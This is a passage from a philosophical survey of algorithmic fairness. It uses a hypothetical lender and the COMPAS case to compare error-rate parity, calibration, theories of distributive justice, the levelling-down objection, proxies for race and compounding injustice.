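Hellman then explains why the appearance is misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, nobody would want the courts to keep to Blackstone's ratio, because there would be no reason to think those people guilty. The ratio depends on who comes before the court as well as on how the court weighs its mistakes. Likewise, the 1,000 extra low-risk applicants who lowered group A's false positive rate would also change the group's ratio of wrongful refusals to missed defaulters from 1:2 to 1:3, though the lender weighs the errors as before.

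The measure is also ambiguous. Hellman defines it as a ratio of error rates but often reasons about numbers of people, and the two versions can give different results. In both groups, the lender makes one wrongful refusal for every two missed defaulters, so it passes if an auditor counts people. It fails if the auditor compares rates, because the ratio of wrongful refusals to missed defaulters is then 20% to 40% in A and 6.7% to 40% in B. Blackstone's ratio compares numbers of people, so counting people fits the argument better, and on that version the lender has no disparity between the groups to explain.

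Hellman treats an unequal ratio between a historically mistreated group and others only as evidence of unfairness. It gives an institution reason to check whether its data are accurate and whether accurate data carry an earlier injustice forward. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this approach to fairness measures in general. But unequal errors are weak evidence for an auditor who already knows that base rates differ, because the auditor should expect them whether or not the data are biased. Hellman's practical argument is stronger. Cleaning up data costs money, and a large gap in errors shows how many people will be harmed if nobody does it.

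### Equal care

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much the decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, rather than on the outcomes each group gets. They draw on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in labour markets and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent a lack of goodwill towards them. Unequal concern affects decisions through the threshold.

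Suppose the lender considers wrongly refusing someone in group A half as bad as a default, but considers the two errors equally bad in group B. Its threshold for B stays at 0.5, while its threshold for A falls to 1/3. It now also refuses everyone in A who scores 0.35, so wrongful refusals in A rise from 100 to 464 and missed defaulters fall from 200 to 4.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King measure care for a group by its ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in that ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Their theory is still closer to the single-threshold view than to ProPublica's, because a lender that cares equally about each group will use one threshold when an error does the same harm in each, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend. A good borrower refused by such a lender cannot complain of unequal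 care, even if error rates differ between groups.

A lender can also show indifference before it sets any threshold, by making no effort to find out which people in a group are good risks.

### Good risks who cannot prove it

Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, even when they would do well. Grant (2023), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this evidentiary unfairness. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both loan default and reoffending, so poor people who would repay or stay out of trouble struggle to distinguish themselves from neighbours who would not.

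Among the lender's good borrowers, 648 of the 750 in group B have the lowest risk score, 0.10, but only 36 of the 500 in group A do. Group A has many reliable people, but few of them have files that make them look safe.

This bears on why the records of harmless people in one group look so much worse, a question Long's argument left open. Unlike a teacher, who can only grade the paper a student hands in, a lender chooses which facts to collect. It might learn far more about some applicants from their rent payments than from a credit history they never had the chance to build. Grant's point is therefore more persuasive when an institution ignores better evidence than when none exists. In the latter case, the unfairness may be real, but it is harder to blame on the lender.

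Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that justice applies to a predictive model itself, separately from the decisions people make with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their view counts a model as unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged group. Relying on such a model reinforces unjust structures, especially if earlier injustice is the reason it works badly. Lazar and Stone reject both the minimalist position that engineers should attend only to a model's performance and leave social costs to policy-makers, and the maximalist position that engineers should forget about criteria for algorithms and build just societies.

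The remedy is a better model for the group that the current one serves badly, so blurring scores until the error rates match would not satisfy Lazar and Stone's requirement. But "unreasonably" and "less accurate" both leave a good deal to judgement. The hypothetical lender misjudges people in group A twice as often as people in group B, which looks like a clear failure if A is disadvantaged. COMPAS is a harder case because it misclassified 36% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants, and it ranked people about equally well in both groups. Someone could accept the requirement and find little wrong with COMPAS except the direction of its errors.

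### When a flag brings help

The direction of an error matters because of its consequences. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint where they can. If a high score led to "greater access to support and opportunities", a higher false positive rate among black defendants would be less of a concern.

Under such a policy, the people with most reason to object would be those who needed help and did not get it. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of black reoffenders, so its errors would now hurt white defendants more, even though the model and its error rates were the same. An auditor therefore cannot tell from error rates alone which group the errors disadvantage.

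Long thinks wrongful detention is probably worse for black defendants. If so, harmless black defendants face greater expected harm than other harmless defendants even when false positive rates are equal. The objection to unequal error rates is fundamentally an objection to unequal burdens, and equalizing the rates only roughly equalizes the burdens.

Hellman agrees that reducing the burden of errors reduces the unfairness, but expects practical difficulties. Mayson acknowledges that courts would have to overcome institutional and cultural barriers. The proposals are also specific to criminal justice. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has no obvious form of support to offer instead.

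### Replying to the argument from base rates

All these defences face the objection that error rates shift with base rates, and with the number of easy cases, even when a decision-maker treats everyone the same. Hedden's rooms are the purest example. Hellman can accept the example because, as Loi and Heitz point out, she never claims that equal error rates are necessary for fairness, and unequal rates can be a useful warning sign despite false alarms. Lazar and Stone can accept it too, because their reasons for caring about a model's performance come from facts about particular societies, and the example involves no history of injustice between room A and room B.

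Grant defends a stronger claim, that fairness does require equalized odds, and so has to change what counts as an error. If a court rates a defendant as a 20% risk and the defendant reoffends, the rating may still have been right. Grant therefore judges a classification by the person's true risk at the time of the decision, and requires that people who really were low-risk have the same chance of being misclassified whatever their group. Hedden's predictor reads each coin's true chance from its label, so on this definition it makes no errors in either room and the counterexample fails. But nobody can observe a defendant's true risk. An auditor who counts arrests is measuring something else, so ProPublica's figures don't directly show that COMPAS violated Grant's requirement.

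Another response compares the risks that individuals face. Hellman discusses Di Bello and O'Neil's principle of equal protection, which requires that everyone face the same risk of mistaken conviction, whatever their group. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but conflicts with moral intuitions in some common situations, such as when the protected trait causally affects the predictor, as race might affect a criminal record through policing. The paper proposes its own principle, which uses causal relationships to decide when the risk of error is fairly allocated.

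The legal scholar Aziz Huq shares Corbett-Davies and Goel's concern about crime in black communities, and would judge a tool by its overall effect on a minority group, including its effect on people it never scores. Hellman replies with the example of an exam. An A or a C is about equally reliable for both sexes, yet 22 of 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. The low grades might help unprepared men who never took the exam, by reducing their competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who deserved an A.

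The reply is convincing about fairness among the people scored. But preventing violence matters more than a slacker's job prospects, and the reply does not settle whether a court should tolerate some unfairness to prevent it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Hellman cites federal survey figures showing that victim and offender were of the same race in 51% of violent victimisations from 2012 to 2015.

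### Attempts to satisfy both sides

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes comparing only matched people. An auditor would pair members of two groups who are alike in everything except the protected trait, then check both predictive parity and equalized odds among the pairs. Matching tends to remove the difference in base rates that makes the two criteria conflict.

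Suppose the lender's score depends on a single feature, and an auditor matches applicants on it. Each group then contributes 200 people with a score of 0.75, 80 with 0.35 and 40 with 0.10. Both groups have a false positive rate of 36%, a false negative rate of 18% and a positive predictive value of 75%, so the disparity disappears. But the auditor has excluded 680 people from each group, and the comparison no longer shows that reliable people in A rarely have good files. Beigang's comparison can detect a lender that treats similar files differently, but it doesn't address Grant's complaint, which is about the files themselves.

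It also assumes that an auditor can separate race from everything associated with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that refuses a black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. If income is separate from race, the two applicants are not alike. But some philosophers think that race consists partly in such disadvantages, and on their view, comparing applicants with the same income may no longer be a comparison of race.

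Nielsen and Stewart keep equalized odds and weaken calibration. Their condition, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to fall within the range of scores the model gives its members. If 25% of a group reoffend and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the model overestimates the group's risk and violates Spanning. They prove that a model can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds with an example of two groups of three people. One person in the first group and two in the second have the outcome. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3, and everyone without it scores 1/3. Both groups therefore have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average among people without it. Each group's base rate also falls within the range of its scores.

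Spanning preserves very little of calibration. In this example everyone who scores 2/3 has the outcome, so the score isn't the probability it appears to be. A model could satisfy Spanning by giving one member of each group a 0 and another a 1. Nielsen and Stewart concede this, but answer that Spanning is only one necessary condition, and that assigning 0s and 1s without knowing who has the outcome can't also guarantee exact equalized odds. In large groups, though, a model that gave a 1 to a random 30% of each group and a 0 to everyone else would satisfy Spanning and have very nearly equal error rates, even though its scores would be unrelated to the outcome.

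Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep full calibration within groups. The impossibility theorems apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output, either a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated and the verdicts, made by applying a common threshold to the score, to have equal error rates. They prove that this is possible if some set of verdicts has equal error rates and, in every group, the share of people with the outcome is at least as high as the threshold among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. Each person's score can then be the share with the outcome among people in their group who received the same verdict.

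The hypothetical lender can do this with a threshold of 0.5, if it refuses people who score exactly 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 400, all scored 0.75 | 300, all scored 0.50 |
| Approved | 600, all scored 0.33 | 700, all scored 0.14 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

Every score is calibrated, but the lender achieved this by discarding information about group B. The lender could produce the new verdicts by refusing 185 of the 200 applicants whose risk is 0.75 and, by lottery, 115 of the 720 whose risk is only 0.10, and giving all 300 a score of 0.50. This harms good borrowers in B without benefiting anyone in A. Lenders who practise redlining exploit the same weakness of calibration.

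Reich and Vijaykumar limit the loss of accuracy by searching for the most accurate scores that meet their conditions. They applied the method to the Broward County data with a threshold of 0.54 and removed the racial gap in error rates while preserving calibration. They acknowledge that predictive values must still differ between groups, so a verdict is better evidence about one group than the other, and that the method makes some scores partly random. Error rates are also equal only at the chosen threshold, or within a narrow band around it if the designer accepts less accurate scores. A court that weighed false positives and false negatives differently would use a different threshold and so need new scores.

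Reich and Vijaykumar's lending test used a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Using the most accurate model, the lender approved 79.5% of the people with higher education who could pay, and 66.1% of those with at most a secondary education. With adjusted scores, it approved 72.7% of each group, at a small cost to the lender. This test equalised approval rates only among people who could pay. Among those who could not, the lender approved 29.9% of the more educated and 33.9% of the less educated. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common practice, reduced approvals among people who could pay to 60.3% and 51.8% respectively, and the lender lost more.

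## Deriving fairness measures from theories of distributive justice

A theory of distributive justice is an account of how a society should share out benefits and burdens. A model used to decide who gets a loan also shares them out, so some writers propose choosing a theory of justice first and then working out which fairness measure follows from it. Defenders of calibration and of equal error rates mostly start with a statistic instead and ask who could complain about it.

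Nearly all the standard measures require some rate to be equal across groups, which makes them look like versions of egalitarianism. Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that computer scientists use "fairness" as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe Binns's paper as one of several attempts to give existing measures a philosophical basis after the fact. But political philosophers disagree about whether equality matters in itself, and non-egalitarian views lead to different measures.

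### The main theories

Strict egalitarians think it is bad for some people to be worse off than others, whatever the cause. Luck egalitarians object only to inequalities that people did not choose. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) illustrates how much may be due to luck. If food fell from the sky onto some people's land, they would have no special claim to it. A farmer who works no harder than a neighbour but has better soil may likewise have no special claim to the larger harvest. The same may be true of what people gain from being born with more talent, or even with a greater capacity for hard work. Most egalitarians do not object to inequalities that result from choice.

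John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), Rawls thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. The difference principle then requires any remaining inequality to benefit the worst off. For example, surgeons may earn three times the usual wage if too few people would do the job for less and everyone gains from having surgeons.

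Prioritarians care about how badly off people are, and do not think the gap between them and others matters in itself. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy and one disabled child, who could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would thrive. Suppose the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but a prioritarian may choose the city because a benefit matters more when it goes to the child who is worse off. Maximin, the extreme version of this view, ranks distributions only by the position of the worst off.

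Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Hertweck and colleagues repeat the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five units each.

On desert-based views, people should get what they deserve. Moral merit is one possible basis for desert, but need or the ability to repay a loan could also justify treating people differently. Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, however it is spread. They would prefer a society where Anna has 1 unit of well-being and Bob has 100 to one where each has 20.

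Some of these theories translate almost directly into formulas. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) scores ways of dividing medical resources among eight patients. The utilitarian score multiplies each patient's chance of survival by how fully the division meets that patient's needs, then adds up the results. The Rawlsian score is how fully the division meets the needs of the worst-served patient, and the egalitarian score is the variance between patients. Loans are harder to score this way because a loan's value to an applicant depends partly on whether the applicant will repay it.

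### Four choices behind a measure

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) break the derivation into four choices. The first is how to measure benefit. For a loan applicant, there are four cases, depending on whether they get the loan and whether they would repay it. The user of the framework gives each case a number, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm.

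The user then decides which groups to compare. Baumann and colleagues require that group membership plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. This would exclude the randomly assigned rooms in Hedden's coin example.

The user must also decide whose claims are equal. A "claim differentiator" is a feature, such as need or merit, that justifies giving some people more than others. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, the user compares just those people across groups.

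What remains is the pattern that counts as just. If U is the average benefit to the people in a group who have equal claims, the main patterns for groups A and B are:

- Equality: U(A) = U(B).
- Maximin: no other available rule would give the worse-off group a higher U.
- Priority: the rule maximises k × U(worse-off group) + U(better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency: U(A) and U(B) are both at least some minimum t.

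Hertweck and colleagues point out that an auditor can check equality or sufficiency from the lender's current figures, but checking maximin also requires knowing what other rules the lender could have used.

The standard measures all use the equality pattern but differ in their other choices. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* sets out which choices correspond to each measure. For the hypothetical lender, the correspondence is as follows.

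| Measure | People compared | Benefit or harm | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All applicants | Getting a loan | 60% | 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | Those who would repay | Getting a loan | 80% | 93.3% |
| Equal false negative rates | Those who would default | Getting a loan | 40% | 40% |
| Equal positive predictive values | Those refused | Missing a loan they would have repaid | 25% | 25% |
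| Calibration | Those with scores of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10 | Being someone who would repay | 25%, 65%, 90% | 25%, 65%, 90% |

Equalized odds combines the second and third rows, and calibration within groups asks for slightly more than equality.

The framework fits some rows better than others. We can ask whether a lender distributes loans justly, but the lender does not distribute the ability to repay, which is the "benefit" in the calibration row. Defenders of calibration care about what a score means, which is not really a matter of distribution.

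The framework is more useful for exposing assumptions. A regulator who requires equal false positive rates for men and women in lending assumes that a loan is worth the same to every man and woman who would repay it. The regulator also assumes that only people who would repay have a claim, so that what happens to defaulters does not matter. A third assumption is that equality is worth having even if both sexes end up worse off. People can reasonably reject any of these assumptions.

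Baumann and colleagues use an invented cancer drug to show how much the measure of benefit can matter. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life over the next year. Treatment reduces the loss to zero for patients who have no side effects but doubles it to 0.8 for those who do, so the drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital treats all patients above that threshold and no others. Patients from a minority group are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

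Statistical parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, and the drug would be expected to harm each additional patient. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.56 years with treatment and 0.4 without it. The hospital might also treat fewer majority patients, who would have benefited. Both groups would then be worse off, because the measure counts treatment as a benefit to everyone who receives it.

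### What each theory finds wrong with the lender

How fair a lender looks depends on the theory used to assess it. For the last two rows of the next table, suppose that an applicant gains 1 from a loan they repay, loses 1 from a loan they default on, and gets 0 if refused.

| Theory | Assumption | Objectionable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Everyone has an equal claim to a loan | 60% of A get a loan, against 80% of B |
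| Desert | Only people who would repay deserve a loan | The lender refuses 20% of good borrowers in A, against 6.7% in B |
| Sufficiency | At least 85% of good borrowers in each group should get a loan | The lender approves only 80% of good borrowers in A |
| Maximin | The worse-off group should do as well as possible | A's average benefit of 0.20, if a better rule is available |
| Utilitarianism | The total benefit should be as large as possible | 450 wrong decisions, whichever group they affect |

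A strict egalitarian and a believer in desert object to different gaps between the groups. A sufficientarian objects because group A's approval rate is below the minimum, and would still object if group B's rate were just as low. If the minimum were 75%, the sufficientarian would not object, since both groups would meet it.

A supporter of maximin can object only to the model, because the lender's threshold is already the best one for group A, the worse-off group. In group A, 400 borrowers repay and gain 1 each, while 200 default and lose 1 each, so the average across the 1,000 applicants is 0.20. Group B's average is 0.60. Moving the threshold for group A either way would lower that group's average. If the lender also approved the applicants who score 0.75, 100 would gain and 300 would lose. If it refused those who score 0.35, 364 people would miss loans they would have repaid, and only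 196 would avoid a default.

That depends on how much a default hurts the borrower. If the harm is less than a third of the benefit of a repaid loan, group A would gain on balance if the lender approved everyone who scores 0.75. A supporter of maximin would then object to all 400 refusals in A, and a lender that had to approve them would lose money. Utilitarians would count the lender's losses as well as the applicants' gains. If a repaid loan helps each side as much as a default hurts it, the current threshold also gives the largest total, and only a better model could improve on it.

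Luck egalitarians and Rawls's followers would need information that the table does not contain. Luck egalitarians would ask why half of group A would default but only a quarter of group B would. If the reason is inherited poverty, the ability to repay is partly a matter of luck and the gap in approvals is suspect. The gap may be acceptable if people in A have chosen to take more financial risks.

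Computer scientists often use "equality of opportunity" to mean that applicants who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one, whatever their group. This is much narrower than Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Under Rawls's principle, an applicant who would default only because a poor background kept them out of steady work has a complaint. The statistical measure misses this complaint because it covers only applicants who would repay.

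Hoda Heidari, Michele Loi and colleagues developed a broader account in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018). As Baumann and colleagues explain, it distinguishes the benefit a person's effort would justify from the benefit the person actually receives, and fairness depends on how the difference is distributed. This clarifies where people disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone still has to decide how much of a repayment record reflects effort.

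Some people would reject this approach entirely. Parfit notes that Robert Nozick denied that most goods are available for anyone to distribute, since they already belong to particular people. On Nozick's view, the question would be whether the lender acquired its money justly and lends it voluntarily. Baumann and colleagues say they do not know how to express such a theory as a fairness measure.

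### From a just ideal to an imperfect predictor

Most theories of justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, whereas fairness measures compare groups under a model that makes mistakes. Hertweck and colleagues argue that this difference matters because, if every individual received what justice required, there would be nothing left to compare between groups. Real systems fall short of the ideal, and their failures may mainly affect one group. In their view, a fairness measure tests how these failures are distributed, not whether the overall distribution is close to just.

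Suppose justice requires the lender to approve everyone who would repay and nobody else. The lender fails 300 people in group A and 150 in group B. The total of 450 measures how far the lender is from the ideal, and the difference in error rates measures how unevenly the failures fall on the two groups. A lender that tossed a coin for each applicant would be very far from the ideal, but with enough applicants its error rates would be about the same in both groups. A teacher who gave an undeserved C to every member of a small group might hardly affect the overall accuracy of a large class's grades, but would still treat that group unfairly.

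Replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory of justice can give absurd results. Suppose people need 10 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 of 100 people have 10.2 units and five have 2. In another, 95 have 9.8 and five have 18. The first group's average is 9.79 and the second's is 10.21. If the rule is that each group's average must reach 10, the first group fails and the second meets it, although five people would starve in the first group and 95 in the second. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that has enough.

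Maximin has the same problem. A policy that helps the group with the lowest average may not help the worst-off individuals if they belong to a group with a high average. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking instead at the worst-off 5% of people, both in the whole population and in each group.

These are strong objections to the group-average formulas for sufficiency and maximin that Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz proposed earlier. Hertweck and colleagues' own tests mostly require failures to be equally common in each group, even when the underlying theory is not egalitarian. They acknowledge the danger that a lender could meet this requirement by failing more people in the group it currently serves better.

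### The levelling-down objection

The hypothetical lender could equalise its false positive rates at 20% by refusing 100 more good borrowers in group B. No additional loans would go to group A. The lender would satisfy the measure, but it is hard to see how this would be fairer to anyone.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and Parfit gave the classic statement of the objection to it. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that removes it must be in one way an improvement. That would include a natural disaster that made the better-off as poor as everyone else, or blinding all the sighted people without helping the blind. Many people find this absurd, because they think an outcome cannot be better in any way if it is better for nobody.

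*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness software commonly levels down, and that its users rarely notice or defend this. Equality can be reached at any level, so the lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving everyone or nobody. Developers usually choose a level by looking for the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and the changes that lose the least accuracy often include making things worse for the group that was doing better.

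In the loan example, a lender seeking accuracy would make only these changes. To bring group B's false positive rate up to 20%, the lender can refuse all 80 applicants who score 0.35 and about 53 of those who score 0.10, chosen by lottery. It then refuses 100 more good borrowers and about 33 more people who would have defaulted, so its total mistakes rise from 450 to about 517. To bring group A's rate down to 6.7% instead, it must approve about 267 more applicants who score 0.75. Only about 67 of them would repay, and mistakes rise to about 583. Levelling down adds half as many mistakes as lowering group A's rate, and no mixture of the two would add fewer.

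The objection is more serious when mistakes can kill people. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point they decide that further false alarms would do too much harm. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

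Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so readers cannot tell whether a smaller difference means that one group is doing better or that another is doing worse. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would show which.

### How egalitarians reply

Most egalitarians are what Parfit calls pluralists. They value well-being as well as equality, so they can oppose levelling down all things considered. They might prefer a world in which everyone is at 150 to one in which half the people are at 101 and half at 200, and still prefer to both a world in which half are at 199 and half at 200. But Parfit thinks they have no principled way to decide how much well-being a given amount of equality is worth. A pluralist regulator would have the same difficulty deciding how many good borrowers in group B to turn down for a smaller gap.

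This reply also does not answer the original objection, because the critic claims that levelling down is not better in any way, and pluralists still think it is better in one way. Parfit (2012) adds that people should reject a moral theory that is wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

Some egalitarians accept the implication. According to Hertweck and colleagues, G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin argue that justice, before it is weighed against other values, requires equality in conditions people did not choose, even if that means levelling down. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the objection can be resisted. Beliefs about desert give this position some support. Many people think it is in one way bad when cruel people flourish, even if their flourishing hurts nobody, which implies that an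 outcome can be in one way bad without being bad for anyone.

Other egalitarians avoid the objection by denying that inequality is bad in itself. On their view, which Parfit calls deontic, inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, and people who are worse off may have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down. This view suits the loan example well because the lender is responsible for its refusals. The lender would have a reason to approve more good borrowers in A but no reason to refuse more in B. However, deontic egalitarians cannot object to inequality that nobody caused. If half the world were at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knew that the other existed, deontic egalitarians could not say that equality at 140 would be better.

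Levelling down can also have good effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as a step towards extending marriage to them. A developer might similarly withhold a model that works well for only one group, to press its owner to improve it for the others. The effect depends heavily on the motive and the setting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which treated residents equally but expressed contempt for those who were Black.

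Taking something from the better-off is easier to justify when the thing taken is scarce. A college that cannot afford to fund women's sport as well as its best-funded men's teams may have to cut the men's budget, but the women then receive some of the money. If the hypothetical lender had a fixed sum to lend, refusing people in B could pay for loans in A. But the lender in the example refuses people in A because of their scores, and money saved in B would not change that. Accurate cancer screening is not scarce in this way either, because detecting a white patient's cancer does not stop the same system from detecting a Black patient's.

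### Minimum standards and the worst-served group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints. A regulator might require the lender to approve at least 85% of the good borrowers in every group. Refusing people in group B would not help the lender meet this standard. It would have to approve about 100 more applicants in A who score 0.75, of whom 25 would repay. Its mistakes would rise from 450 to 500.

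The other 75 would default. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, group A's average benefit would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. A minimum standard prevents levelling down, but a badly chosen one can still harm the people it is meant to protect, as statistical parity did in the cancer-drug example. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which requirements meant to make decisions fairer leave some subgroups much worse off. A regulator therefore needs to know how approval affects the people who receive it, which a rate alone does not show.

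Somebody also has to choose the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people then have to argue about how much harm is acceptable in a particular setting. They concede that levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods for the same degree of equality. A minimum also allows large gaps between groups that meet it. A lender that approved 85% of good borrowers in A and all of them in B would pass. A sufficientarian could accept this, but someone worried about bias against A might not.

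Baumann and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, requiring equality only if doing so leaves no group worse off. If benefit means a good borrower's chance of a loan, the lender would have to approve the 267 extra applicants in A. But if benefit also accounts for the harm of defaulting, those approvals would make A worse off, and the condition would rule them out.

Another option is to improve results for the group the model serves worst. According to Hertweck and colleagues, Martinez and others proposed a method for this in 2020. It considers only models where no group could do better without another doing worse, and selects the one whose lowest group accuracy is highest. Applied to the hypothetical lender, the method would concentrate on group A. It could change nothing with the existing scores, because the threshold already minimises mistakes for A. It would favour a new model that used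 better evidence about applicants in A, as Lazar and Stone's theory would also require. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness software usually treats the data and available resources as fixed, although collecting more informative data or paying for more cancer screening could reduce a gap without harming anyone.

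## Reasons not to act on accurate data about an unjust society

Better data can close a gap that comes from weak evidence, but some gaps come from real differences in people's circumstances. Suppose group A in the lending example consists of Black applicants and group B of white applicants, and the score depends only on family wealth. Applicants with few assets score 0.75, those with moderate assets score 0.35, and those with substantial assets score 0.10. At each level of wealth, Black and white applicants default equally often. The lender has correct records and does not know anyone's race. It still refuses 400 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of the 1,000 white applicants, because past discrimination in jobs and housing left more Black families with few assets.

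Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes accurate data about the effects of injustice from data that injustice has made inaccurate. If managers underrate women who work as well as men, more careful measurement will correct the record, but measuring wealth more carefully will only confirm that a gap caused by injustice exists.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that accurate predictions about an unjust society can hardly avoid being more pessimistic about disadvantaged groups. If a model were no more pessimistic about a disadvantaged group than about others, either the model would be distorted or the disadvantage would not really be a disadvantage. Hellman and Eidelson both think the lender has a reason not to follow its accurate scores automatically, but they disagree about what that reason is.

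### Why deleting race leaves the pattern in place

Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, leaves gender out of its scores. This approach, known as fairness through unawareness, rests on the idea that a lender cannot discriminate by a trait it doesn't know. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, considers this futile, because any dataset rich enough to be useful almost inevitably contains other features that reveal the trait.

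Suppose another lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants and knows only their race. It gives every Black applicant a score of 0.50 and every white applicant a score of 0.25, a gap of 25 points. A regulator then makes it delete race, so it uses neighbourhood instead. Suppose 90% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white applicants live in the north of the city, and neighbourhood makes no difference to default within either group. Then 47.5% of northerners default, compared with 27.5% of southerners. The average score is now 0.455 for Black applicants and 0.295 for white applicants, a gap of 16 points. Adding a second, independent feature that reveals race equally well would widen the gap to almost 20 points.

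Deleting a protected attribute from the data can also lead to unfair results. Hinsch points out that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but pay the same for car insurance when insurers ignore gender.

A ban on using race therefore achieves little unless it also covers proxies for race, and people disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts, which differ on whether the first lender uses family wealth as a proxy for race.

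| Account | A feature is a proxy for race if | Is family wealth a proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | It correlates strongly with race | Unclear: 67% of applicants with few assets are Black, but 60% of Black applicants have more |
| Information value | It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with race | No: it predicts default within each race |
| Explanation | It picks out the people it does because of past injustice against the group | Yes |
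| Intention | Someone uses it in order to select by race | Not unless the lender chose it for that purpose |

In 1979, the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for government jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex. It did so partly because the people without the preference included many men as well as women, and partly because nothing showed that the legislature had adopted the law to exclude women. These reasons correspond to the first and last accounts, and both allow a rule that in practice reserved an advantage for men.

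The account based on information value works well for an algorithm that marks down programmers who went to women's colleges. If attending one of these colleges predicts poor performance only because it reveals an applicant's sex, a ban on using sex should also cover attendance. But zip codes are not a proxy for race on this account, because they also predict loan default through income.

The account based on intention leaves open whether a good motive makes a difference. For example, a university might try to admit more Black students by choosing criteria that do not mention race. According to the encyclopedia, Starr and Hellman both argued in 2024 that race-neutral means of promoting diversity are permissible, while others disagree.

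Explanatory accounts come closest to capturing what troubles people about the lender, but a ban based on them would exclude too much data. Past discrimination has affected Black Americans' incomes, education, health and credit records as well as their wealth, and a lender that could use none of these would know very little about its applicants. More plausibly, this history gives the lender a reason for caution that other reasons can sometimes outweigh.

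### Carrying an earlier wrong forward

Hellman has developed this idea into a general principle about how to treat victims of injustice. Applied to the lender, the argument is:

1. Someone compounds an injustice if they take it, or its direct effects, as a reason for treating the victim worse, and so deepen the harm.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
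3. The lender refuses Black applicants because they have few assets, and many have few assets because of discrimination.
4. The lender therefore has a moral reason not to refuse them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

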